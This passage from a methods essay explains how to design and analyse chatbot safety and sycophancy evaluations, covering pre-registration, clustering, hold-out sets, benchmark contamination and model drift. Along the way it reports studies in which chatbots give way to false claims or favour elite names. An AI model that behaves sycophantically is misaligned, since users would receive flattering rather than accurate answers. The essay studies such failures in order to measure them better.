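Equivalence on average can also hide differences between models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without software that organises their work into steps, and pre-registered an equivalence margin of 2 points. Two kinds of software each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. A third kind lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The average of those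 two changes is a rise of only 1 point.

### What zero failures shows

If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 300 independent conversations, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The upper 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which 300 conversations would contain no failures 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1.0%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of conversations.

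The limit is much higher if the conversations share scenarios. With 30 scenarios, ten conversations on each and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 55. The rule of three then gives a limit of about 5.5%. This figure is rough, and a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios, gives 3.4% with the same ICC. Researchers can't estimate the ICC from data without any failures, so they have to borrow a value from similar data or report limits for several ICCs. The limit rises to about 10% if every conversation on a scenario would end the same way.

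The chance of missing a problem also depends on how failures are distributed across scenarios. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations overall. If every scenario carries the same 1% risk, a test of 300 conversations has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the chatbot always fails in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, a test of 30 scenarios has a 74% chance of finding none, however many times researchers repeat each one.

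Direct testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model trained to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures before or after the training, so they couldn't show whether the training had helped, but a few hundred thousand attempts showed that it had.

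Their less compute-intensive method reverses the effect of the training and continues past the original model until failures are common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the trained model. In 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs the word probabilities of the model before and after training, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial chatbots.

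*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates testing where failures are most likely. The results then need to be reweighted to match the original mix of cases, or they will overstate the overall failure rate.

### From test scenarios to real use

Even a valid upper limit of 1% on the failure rate applies only to the population of conversations that the researchers sampled at random. If a language model wrote the scenarios, that population is whatever the same model and prompt would produce. Real users may hold longer conversations, use other languages or raise subjects that nobody thought to test.

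In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast the risk of harmful responses in real use, where a model receives many more queries. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the worst case in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. But the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

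A low failure rate on deliberately hard scenarios suggests a low rate in everyday use only if the scenarios are at least as hard as the conversations people actually have, including unusual ones.

A stronger argument would start from a random sample of real conversations, or from failure rates for each type of conversation, weighted by how common that type is in real use. The failure rate for any type left out of the test has to be treated as unknown. If a test covers 95% of real conversations and puts their failure rate below 1%, the overall rate could still be almost 6%, because the other 5% could all fail.

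## What does pre-registration prevent, and what should a plan contain?

Even a large study with an accurate judge and the right clusters can mislead if the researchers pick their analysis after seeing which one gives the result they hoped for. Pre-registration makes this harder to do and easier to detect. Before seeing any results, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan in a document whose date others can verify.

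### How the choices multiply

Suppose researchers test whether a new system prompt makes chatbots give in to false claims less often. Every option in this table is defensible.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to report | Any of three | 3 |
| Simulated user's prompt | Polite, insistent or hostile | 3 |
| Judge | Either of two language models | 2 |
| Threshold for giving in | A score of at least 2, or at least 3, on a four-point scale | 2 |
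| Exclusions | Drop refusals, or count them as holding firm | 2 |
| Turn window | First five replies, last five or all 20 | 3 |
| Metric | Share of replies that give in, or share of conversations with any such reply | 2 |

Together they allow 432 analyses. If the system prompt has no effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which gives the earlier figure of 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100. Many of the 432 analyses reuse the same conversations, so the true chance is lower than the formula gives, but still far above 5%.

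Researchers can cause the same problem with a single test. For example, they might test only the last five replies because they noticed that those differ most. If the data had looked different, they would have tested something else. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on language models are especially exposed to selective reporting, because another run takes seconds, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro measured anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates, under 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects much larger than people typically show. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions,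 but someone could still pick three models that show anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

The choice of judge and prompt can determine a study's result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompt wordings. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 68.3% of the true differences, at least one combination reversed the direction.

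Fixing the model and prompt in advance would prevent a search for such combinations, but it would not make the labels accurate. Even without a search, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. A pre-registered study therefore still needs human labels to check its judge. It also needs to use the right clusters, because registering a pooled test does not lower the test's false positive rate.

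### What corrections for multiple testing can and cannot do

Family-wise corrections limit the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, m. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off.

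Other methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Schessl used on the 202 conversations, sorts the p-values from all m tests from smallest to largest. It finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the findings with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose a study tests ten traits and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.05. Without correction, five traits are significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni or Holm, and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. A family-wise correction, such as Bonferroni or Holm, suits a study in which even one false positive would be a serious problem. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Benjamini–Hochberg does, suits a search for traits worth studying further.

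Neither approach corrects for analyses that researchers ran but did not report, because both depend on m. Suppose the team tried 20 wordings of the judge's prompt, tested ten traits with each, and published only the results from the best wording. With m = 10 the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.005, but the team ran 200 tests, so it should be 0.00025. If no effects existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one wording gave a result below the 0.005 cut-off. Readers need a plan written in advance to know what m should be.

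### A plan for a chatbot study

Suppose researchers suspect that chatbot A gives in to false medical claims more often than chatbot B. The following plan would leave them little to decide after collecting the data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A gives in more often than B |
| Estimand | A's rate minus B's, over English conversations in which an adult repeats a false claim about a medicine in five messages; the rate is the share of conversations with at least one endorsement |
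| System version | Dated version of each model, with its system prompt, temperature and dates of access |
| Scenario sampling | 100 claims drawn at random from a list of 600; ten conversations on each claim with each chatbot |
| Judge and rubric | Model version, full prompt, scoring rules and threshold; two people label 200 random conversations from each chatbot |
| Cluster level | The false claim |
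| Exclusions | Rerun a technical failure once with the same settings, then drop it; count refusals as holding firm |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 2,000 conversations, with no tests before then |
| Primary test | Difference between the chatbots on the same claims, clustered by claim, two-sided at 5%; Holm's method for all secondary tests |
| Result for the claim | The whole 95% interval is above zero |
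| Result against the claim | The whole 95% interval is below 3 points, the smallest gap that would matter |

Without a stopping rule, researchers can keep adding conversations until the result is significant. If they test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

If a plan states only which result would support the claim, researchers can call every other outcome inconclusive. Stating which result would count against it as well lets them check whether the study could detect either one. With the correlations assumed earlier for shared scenarios, and ignoring judge error, this design has about an 82% chance of supporting the claim if the true rates are 15% and 10%. But if both rates are 10%, it has slightly less than a 50% chance of producing a result against the claim. Raising that chance to 80% would take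 about 220 false claims instead of 100.

The plan should also describe the development work that preceded it. Vaccaro's template includes questions about how many prompt wordings and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 wordings is acceptable, but the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern. If the researchers intend to check whether the result holds with other prompts or models, the plan should list those prompts and models, and the paper should report the results for all of them.

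Some decisions have to wait for a pilot. Vaccaro allows for this with staged plans, which state the decision rule in advance. For example, a team could plan to use a harder list, already written, in the main study if both chatbots give in to fewer than 2% of claims in the pilot.

### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations in general, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. It borrows its structure from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s protocol for data-mining projects.

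| Phase | Main work |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test, the success criteria, the resources and the risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods, and specify the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and pre-register it |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the experiment, run pilots, then collect and clean the data |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
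| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, explain deviations from the plan and file the final report |

Teams may register the plan publicly or privately, and may depart from it as long as they document and explain each change. PREP-Eval also lets them revise the analysis and the exclusion rules after a first look at the data in phase 5. Disclosure helps readers spot such a revision, but the p-value from the revised analysis no longer has its usual meaning. A chatbot study that follows the protocol should therefore run the original analysis as well and report both. Its plan also has to specify the cluster level, since the protocol's task list for planning the analysis doesn't include it.

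Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases:

- finding prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods
- testing whether AI agents treat each other fairly
- evaluating a customer-service agent
- measuring the diversity and coverage of test cases
- evaluating language models that incorporate metacognition
- choosing between two face-recognition systems

The GPT-3, fairness and metacognition cases cover all six phases, while the other three stop at the plan. The face-recognition case is hypothetical, and the other five reconstruct existing studies. The cases show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not whether using it changes the results, because no team followed it from the start.

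### Does registration change results?

Evidence on pre-registration comes from medicine and psychology. Medical journal editors made prospective registration a condition of publication in 2005, but Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) note in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that many trials were still registered late or not at all. The review *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of trials registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015.

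*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not declared a main outcome in advance.

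However, registration coincided exactly with the period, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened, so registration can't have set their outcome measures before they began.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. The share of positive results was almost identical, but the pre-registered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a power analysis (55% against 23%).

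Three earlier comparisons, by Scheel and colleagues, Toth and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz, had found fewer positive results in pre-registered work. Schäfer and Schwarz's *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019) also found smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.16, against 0.36 in work that was not pre-registered. All three comparisons included registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. This also keeps a preference for positive results from affecting the journal's decision, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to pre-registration alone.

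Parapsychology is an unusual test of pre-registration because, if psychic abilities do not exist, every significant result in their favour is a false positive. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared studies from a specialist registry with unregistered studies from the same journals.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% |
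| Psychology (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |
| Psychology (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology (Wiseman and Watt) | 16% | 47% |

The parapsychology registry reviews every confirmatory plan, asks for changes to almost all of them, and publishes them permanently. Wiseman and Watt suggest that this scrutiny is why the registry appears to work better than ordinary ones. Their explanation is plausible, but Watt helped found the registry, and 15 of its 53 confirmatory studies had not posted results. The 16% is also well above the 5% that chance alone would produce, so registration may not have removed every source of false positives.

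None of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to be registered, and researchers who register may be more careful in other ways. Overall, the evidence supports reviewed, public plans more than it supports registration as a formality.

### Objections and replies

Developers may update or withdraw a chatbot during a study. In the plan, researchers can name a fixed version and state what they will do if it becomes unavailable. Vaccaro also recommends archiving all inputs and outputs, since a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Running the same set of conversations at the start and end of data collection would help reveal such a change.

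Another worry is that plans discourage exploration, when some of the most important findings about chatbots have been surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory, and Carro and colleagues say the same. Researchers can then test a surprising result on new conversations.

It is harder to stop researchers from running the whole study first and writing the plan afterwards. The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result, so committing to a plan is more necessary. But Vaccaro's remedy, disclosing pilots, relies on researchers' honesty. Carro and colleagues hope that feedback on public plans will deter researchers from writing them afterwards, because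 a team that had already finished its study couldn't make the changes reviewers ask for. With chatbots, though, the team could often run the study again.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering an analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged which of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time, so the researchers counted it as a false effect if a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 false effects, 32 disappeared with the next model. In a second task, detecting AI-written text, 17 of 23 disappeared.

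These figures don't show that new models are unusually hard to manipulate. About a quarter of all usable results in the diary task reached 53%, so a combination chosen without looking at the results would have missed that threshold on the next model about three times in four. Most of the false effects were probably luck, which any fresh test would expose. The 12 that remained are more than a test at the 5% level should allow, but 53% of 100 diary pairs is a very weak threshold. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional test would require 59%.

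This method can't test a claim about a chatbot that already exists, but it could supply the model that acts as judge. A team could register its study and then score the conversations with the next eligible model released, provided human labels confirm that model's accuracy. In the paper's data, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

A plan can also be too vague to constrain the analysis, as "We will exclude low-quality conversations" is. Wiseman and Watt report that even in medicine, the published main outcome differs from the registered one in about a third of registered trials. Kelly and colleagues therefore want an independent party to confirm that a plan is complete and dated before data collection. A team can check its own plan by giving two analysts the plan and the same made-up data and seeing whether they get the same number.

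Finally, safety findings may be urgent. A team that finds a chatbot recommending lethal doses should report it immediately. Documented conversations are enough to show that a chatbot can do this, and the team can estimate how often it happens later, in a planned study. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol doesn't suit very short deadlines, but they cite the UK AI Security Institute, which uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations.

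### Keeping a plan private

Some plans need to stay confidential temporarily, for instance because the test scenarios could help people misuse a model. A registry can hold a dated plan under embargo and publish it later. Alternatively, the team can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file. Changing even one character of the plan changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. The team has to publish the hash somewhere that doesn't let them backdate it.

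A hash proves that a plan existed but not that it was the only one. A team could write 14 private plans with different predictions and reveal whichever came true. If the tests were independent and no effects existed, the chance of at least one success would be just over half. Thomas and colleagues point to two safeguards. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework requires plans to become public after an embargo.

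Escrow gives stronger protection. The team deposits every plan with an outside body before collecting data. That body can then confirm the date, say how many plans it received, and compare the chosen plan with the published paper without revealing the scenarios.

A plan that is only "available on request" offers none of these checks. Its authors could edit it, lose it or refuse to share it, and readers can't tell how many other plans existed. Schessl's plan for the 50 held-out conversations was available only on request, so readers have to trust the author that it came before the results.

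## How should a finding be tested on held-out conversations?

Researchers can pre-register questions they thought of before collecting data. If they notice a pattern while exploring the data, they need to test it on conversations that played no part in its discovery. They can keep some conversations aside as a hold-out set or collect new ones.

### Why selected findings shrink

Chance inflates some results and deflates others, and researchers are more likely to notice the inflated ones. In the earlier example, two chatbots have true sycophancy rates of 10% and 15%. With 200 conversations per chatbot, the observed gap averages 8.6 points among studies that find a significant difference. Repeats of those studies would average the true gap of 5 points, so the finding would seem to shrink by about 40% even if neither chatbot had changed.

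Statistically significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. In a very small study, an estimate can be significant only if it is exaggerated. For example, with two groups of 33 people and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the observed effect has to be about 0.49, or 2.5 times the true effect, to reach significance (*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, 2019).

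Published effects also shrink when tested on new data. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala looked for warning signs that a chatbot's reasoning was about to fail. In the main data, failure over the next five turns was 1.65 times as likely in the highest-risk state as in the lowest. The ratio was 1.25 in one held-out set and 1.55 in another. In social science, a team led by Andrew Tyner retested 274 findings. According to The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, about 55% held up, with effects roughly half their original size.

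### Building the hold-out set

Researchers should split the data at the highest level of clustering, never by turn. They should split by user if people hold several conversations, by scenario family if some scenarios are rewordings of others, and by source if the scenarios come from several collections.

Suppose the chatbot in the invented study of false claims gives in at every turn of a conversation or at none. Half of the 200 simulated users have names, but the names don't affect the chatbot's behaviour. By chance, it gives in to 37 of the 100 named users and 23 of the 100 unnamed ones, a gap of 14 points. If the researchers divide the 4,000 turns at random, each half gets about ten turns from every conversation, so the 14-point gap in the exploratory half reappears almost exactly in the hold-out half. If they divide whole conversations instead, a chance gap in one half has no tendency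 to reappear in the other.

Leakage between the halves is still large when turns from the same conversation are only partly similar. With an ICC of 0.3 and ten turns from each conversation in each half, about 81% of a gap that arose by chance in one half would carry over to the other, on average.

Reworded scenarios leak in the same way, as Qiu found with mathematics problems that shared an original question. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe answers from reasoning models, avoided this by removing near-duplicates from a pool of public prompts before setting 2,000 aside. It also used a separate test set, built from four collections outside the pool, to check whether the results held for prompts from other sources.

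Researchers need to settle the metric, the threshold, the judge and its prompt, and the exclusions before looking at the held-out conversations. Tuning the judge's prompt on those conversations would leak information, as a bad split does.

The hold-out set also has to be large enough to detect the effect researchers should expect, which is smaller than the one first observed. Suppose the first study found rates of 9.5% and 18%, a gap of 8.5 points. A power calculation for that gap gives about 250 conversations per chatbot. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, however, a hold-out set of that size has only 40% power. Planning for half the observed gap takes about 890 conversations per chatbot and gives 89% power at the same true rates. With simulated users, running new conversations on unused scenarios is often easier than dividing an already small data set.

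Once everything is fixed, the researchers open the hold-out set, run the analysis once and report the result whatever it is.

### What each kind of replication supports

| Test | Claim that a success supports |
|---|---|
| New conversations with the same users and models | The pattern was not an accident of the original conversations |
| New users or scenarios | The finding applies to the population that supplied them |
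| New models or versions | The finding is not specific to one version |
| An independent team with its own conversations | The finding does not depend on the first team's unreported choices |

Schessl's held-out conversations provide only the first kind of test because they came from the same five users as the rest. Pendyala's held-out sets came from the same public collection as the main data and contained only GPT conversations, so they cannot support a claim about other chatbots. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that language model researchers have to test separately whether results hold across prompts, tasks, model families and versions.

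A test on new models may confirm the direction of a finding but not its size or form. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to fund a startup and how much to invest, varying only the founder's name and university. In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities received more on average. But an older DeepSeek model mainly gave them larger amounts, while its successor, tested a year later, mainly funded them more often. The gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the gap in the amount among funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. A replication that measured only the amount among funded founders would have suggested that most of the preference had disappeared.

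### Deciding what counts as success

Researchers often count a replication as successful if the result is significant again in the same direction. Schessl's replication rates of 57% and 30% are based on this rule. In the example above, a real 5-point gap would fail this test two times in three if the hold-out set had 200 conversations per chatbot. With a very large hold-out set, a gap too small to matter could pass.

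A study is more informative if it reports one interval for the new gap and another for the difference between the original and new gaps. The next table shows both intervals for a case where the original gap was 8.5 points, from 200 conversations per chatbot, and the smallest gap that would matter is 3 points.

| New conversations per chatbot | New gap (95% interval) | Significant again? | Fall from the original gap (95% interval) | Conclusion |
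|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 (−2.4 to 10.4) | No | 4.5 (−4.7 to 13.7) | Inconclusive |
| 900 | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.0) | Yes | 3.5 (−3.9 to 10.9) | A real gap of uncertain size |
| 5,000 | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) | Yes | 7.0 (0.2 to 13.8) | A real gap, but too small to matter |

The interval for the fall shows whether the two results conflict. In the first row it includes zero, so the new result is compatible with the original even though it is not significant. But with studies this small, even a new gap of zero would have been compatible. Some fall is also likely even when a finding is real, because researchers picked the original result for its size. The verdict should therefore depend mainly on the interval for the new gap.

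The retests of 274 social science findings show why a simple count of successes can mislead. The retests had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but a study with exactly 99% power for the original effect has only about 57% power for one half as large. Some of the findings that failed to replicate were therefore probably real but smaller. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined 13 ways of judging success in this project and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to judge whether a finding replicated. Methods that combined each original result with its retest found a significant effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method.

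### Using one hold-out set repeatedly

A hold-out set loses its value if researchers use its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 exploratory records and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule was right more than 63% of the time on the hold-out set because it combined many features that each happened to correlate slightly with the held-out labels.

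A chatbot team would make the same mistake if it kept adjusting its judge's prompt and checking the hold-out set to see whether the result had improved.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits researchers' access to the hold-out set. For each question, it compares the averages in the exploratory data and the hold-out set. If the two are close, it returns the exploratory average, so the researchers learn only that the data sets agree. Otherwise it returns the hold-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false result.

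The formal guarantee requires far more data than most chatbot studies have. Answering ten questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would take about four million independent records by the paper's formula. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these values for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 held-out records, which is still far more than a few hundred conversations. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no. Most chatbot teams would do better to use each held-out set once and collect new conversations for the next finding. If they reuse a set, they should report how many times.

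### When test conversations leak into training

Public test conversations can end up in the training data of later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this by letting four base models keep writing after answering a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions, although neither was in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The adjusted score may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

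*CoEval* (2026) describes a controlled example of the problem. The researchers trained a very small model on 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions, while the stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

Not every public test has this problem. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, compared scores on public and private questions across 47 model configurations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions.

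The effect of leakage on safety tests is harder to measure. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated the prompts of a public safety test from 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the safety scores of 14 models were on average 0.06 lower with the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 0.20 lower. Training on the old prompts could explain this, but the new prompts may be harder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing all their scenarios at once and choosing at random which to publish. A later model that does better on the published scenarios than on the unpublished ones has probably seen the published ones or something close to them.

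The same design would suit sycophancy tests, since a chatbot trained on published scenarios might resist only the false claims in those scenarios. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test with private questions, points out that contamination cannot be undone but acknowledges that secrecy makes results harder to reproduce.

### When the model changes or disappears

Researchers can rerun a study only while the model is available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by the time of publication or planned to do so within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models it studied became unavailable within three months of data collection.

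A chatbot's behaviour can change greatly while its model name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, repeated 14 scenarios from another group's test, in which a simulated user explores delusions and conspiracy theories. In the original test, in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy, as positive behaviour, such as pushback. In October, under the same model name, the balance was reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results were similar both times, so a difference in procedure between the two groups is a less likely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point the ChatGPT-5 model name at updated versions.

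A dated version name is safer, but Facchini's results suggest that it doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations in a year. The fall was significant when Facchini treated every response as independent, but not after clustering by founder's name. The nine effects in the audit did change significantly as a group (p = 0.005). A further run five weeks later gave 0.38, which gives some indication of how much the result varies over a short period.

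*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) recommends recording a model's name, collection dates and reference measurements of the model's behaviour. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) advises studies of proprietary models to include at least one open model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that anyone with enough computing power can run a known version of an open-weight model.

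If the original model is no longer available, other researchers can still use saved transcripts to rescore the conversations with a different judge, have people label them, or change the threshold and clustering. This checks the scoring and analysis, but it cannot show what the chatbot would have done in other conversations.

Repeating an analysis on the same data is a valuable check. UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, a university's summary of a large project, reports that 74% of 504 reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion, but that all five analysts agreed with that conclusion in only 34% of the 100 studies. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that independent teams fully reproduced 58% of articles from the final data but only 28% from the raw data.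 Chatbot researchers should therefore save the raw transcripts, every verdict from the judge, and the code that turns them into the final data.

### When a hold-out set costs too much

Hold-out sets should not be required. If researchers fixed their hypothesis and analysis before collecting any data, the whole study is already a fresh test, and splitting the data would only reduce its statistical power.

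Small, labour-intensive studies also have little data to spare for a hold-out set. Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply, for 14 scenarios with each model. If the team had held out four scenarios, a confidence interval from those four would typically have been nearly three times as wide as one from all 14.

Cross-validation by cluster makes fuller use of such data. With 14 scenarios, researchers choose the metric and threshold using 13, test the choice on the one left out, and repeat until every scenario has been left out once. The average result estimates how well the procedure works on a new scenario. They have to repeat every choice in each round, because a metric chosen after looking at all 14 scenarios already reflects the one left out. Dwork and colleagues warn that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have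 prevented the false result in their noise experiment. Cross-validation therefore works for choices a computer can repeat, but not for a hunch someone formed while reading all the transcripts.

Researchers may be unable to share sensitive conversations, such as those of people in crisis, or to collect more. An outside organisation that holds similar conversations could run the fixed analysis and return only the results. If that is also impossible, researchers can label the finding as exploratory and shrink the estimate towards zero, following van Zwet and Cator.

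## How do these checks change published claims about safety and sycophancy?

The checks rarely overturn a large difference between two conditions tested on the same material. They weaken claims about small effects and model rankings more, and claims that a chatbot no longer does something harmful most of all.

### A small effect in 225,000 answers

In 2024 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of whether GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, favours prestigious universities when it reviews research. The researchers paired each of 30 medical abstracts with each of 30 universities, ten from each of three prestige tiers. For each pairing, they asked the model 250 times whether to accept the abstract. It accepted abstracts 38.4% of the time with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one.

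*Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 225,000 answers twice, once treating them all as independent and once using a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for abstract and university.

| Comparison with mid-tier | Odds ratio, answers independent | Odds ratio, mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
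| Low-tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

Gallo and colleagues calculate from an intraclass correlation of 0.69, measured on the log-odds scale, that 250 answers to one prompt carry as much information as 1.45 independent answers. On the yes-or-no scale, the correlation would be roughly 0.5 and the 250 answers would be equivalent to about two independent ones. The repeats added almost no information on either scale.

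For the comparison between tiers, however, the published rates and p-values imply that the correction multiplied the variance by about 11, much less than a hundredfold. This is because every abstract appeared with every university, so an abstract that GPT-3.5 tended to accept raised the acceptance rate in all three tiers. With only ten universities in each tier, a few that happened to have high acceptance rates could produce a gap of one percentage point.

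The original researchers replied to an earlier criticism that repeated answers might count as independent samples. This is reasonable for a claim about these exact 900 prompts, and GPT-3.5 did accept these abstracts slightly more often with these ten top-tier names. But the data do not show whether it favours prestigious universities in general, which is what most readers would want to know. Bias can't be ruled out, since the interval includes odds of acceptance up to 22% higher.

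Newer models can vary even less when given the same prompt again. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the typical ICC for repeated answers to one prompt was 0.93, but results from different wordings of the prompt correlated at only 0.53 on average. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore have learned more from new wordings than from repeats.

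### SycEval's problem is its design

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 mathematical and medical questions. A scripted user objected to each answer in four steps, starting with a bare objection, then adding a claim of expertise, an invented justification and finally an invented citation. In a second version, the objection came before the model answered. The models gave way in 58.19% of 15,345 replies, ranging from 56.71% for ChatGPT to 62.47% for Gemini.

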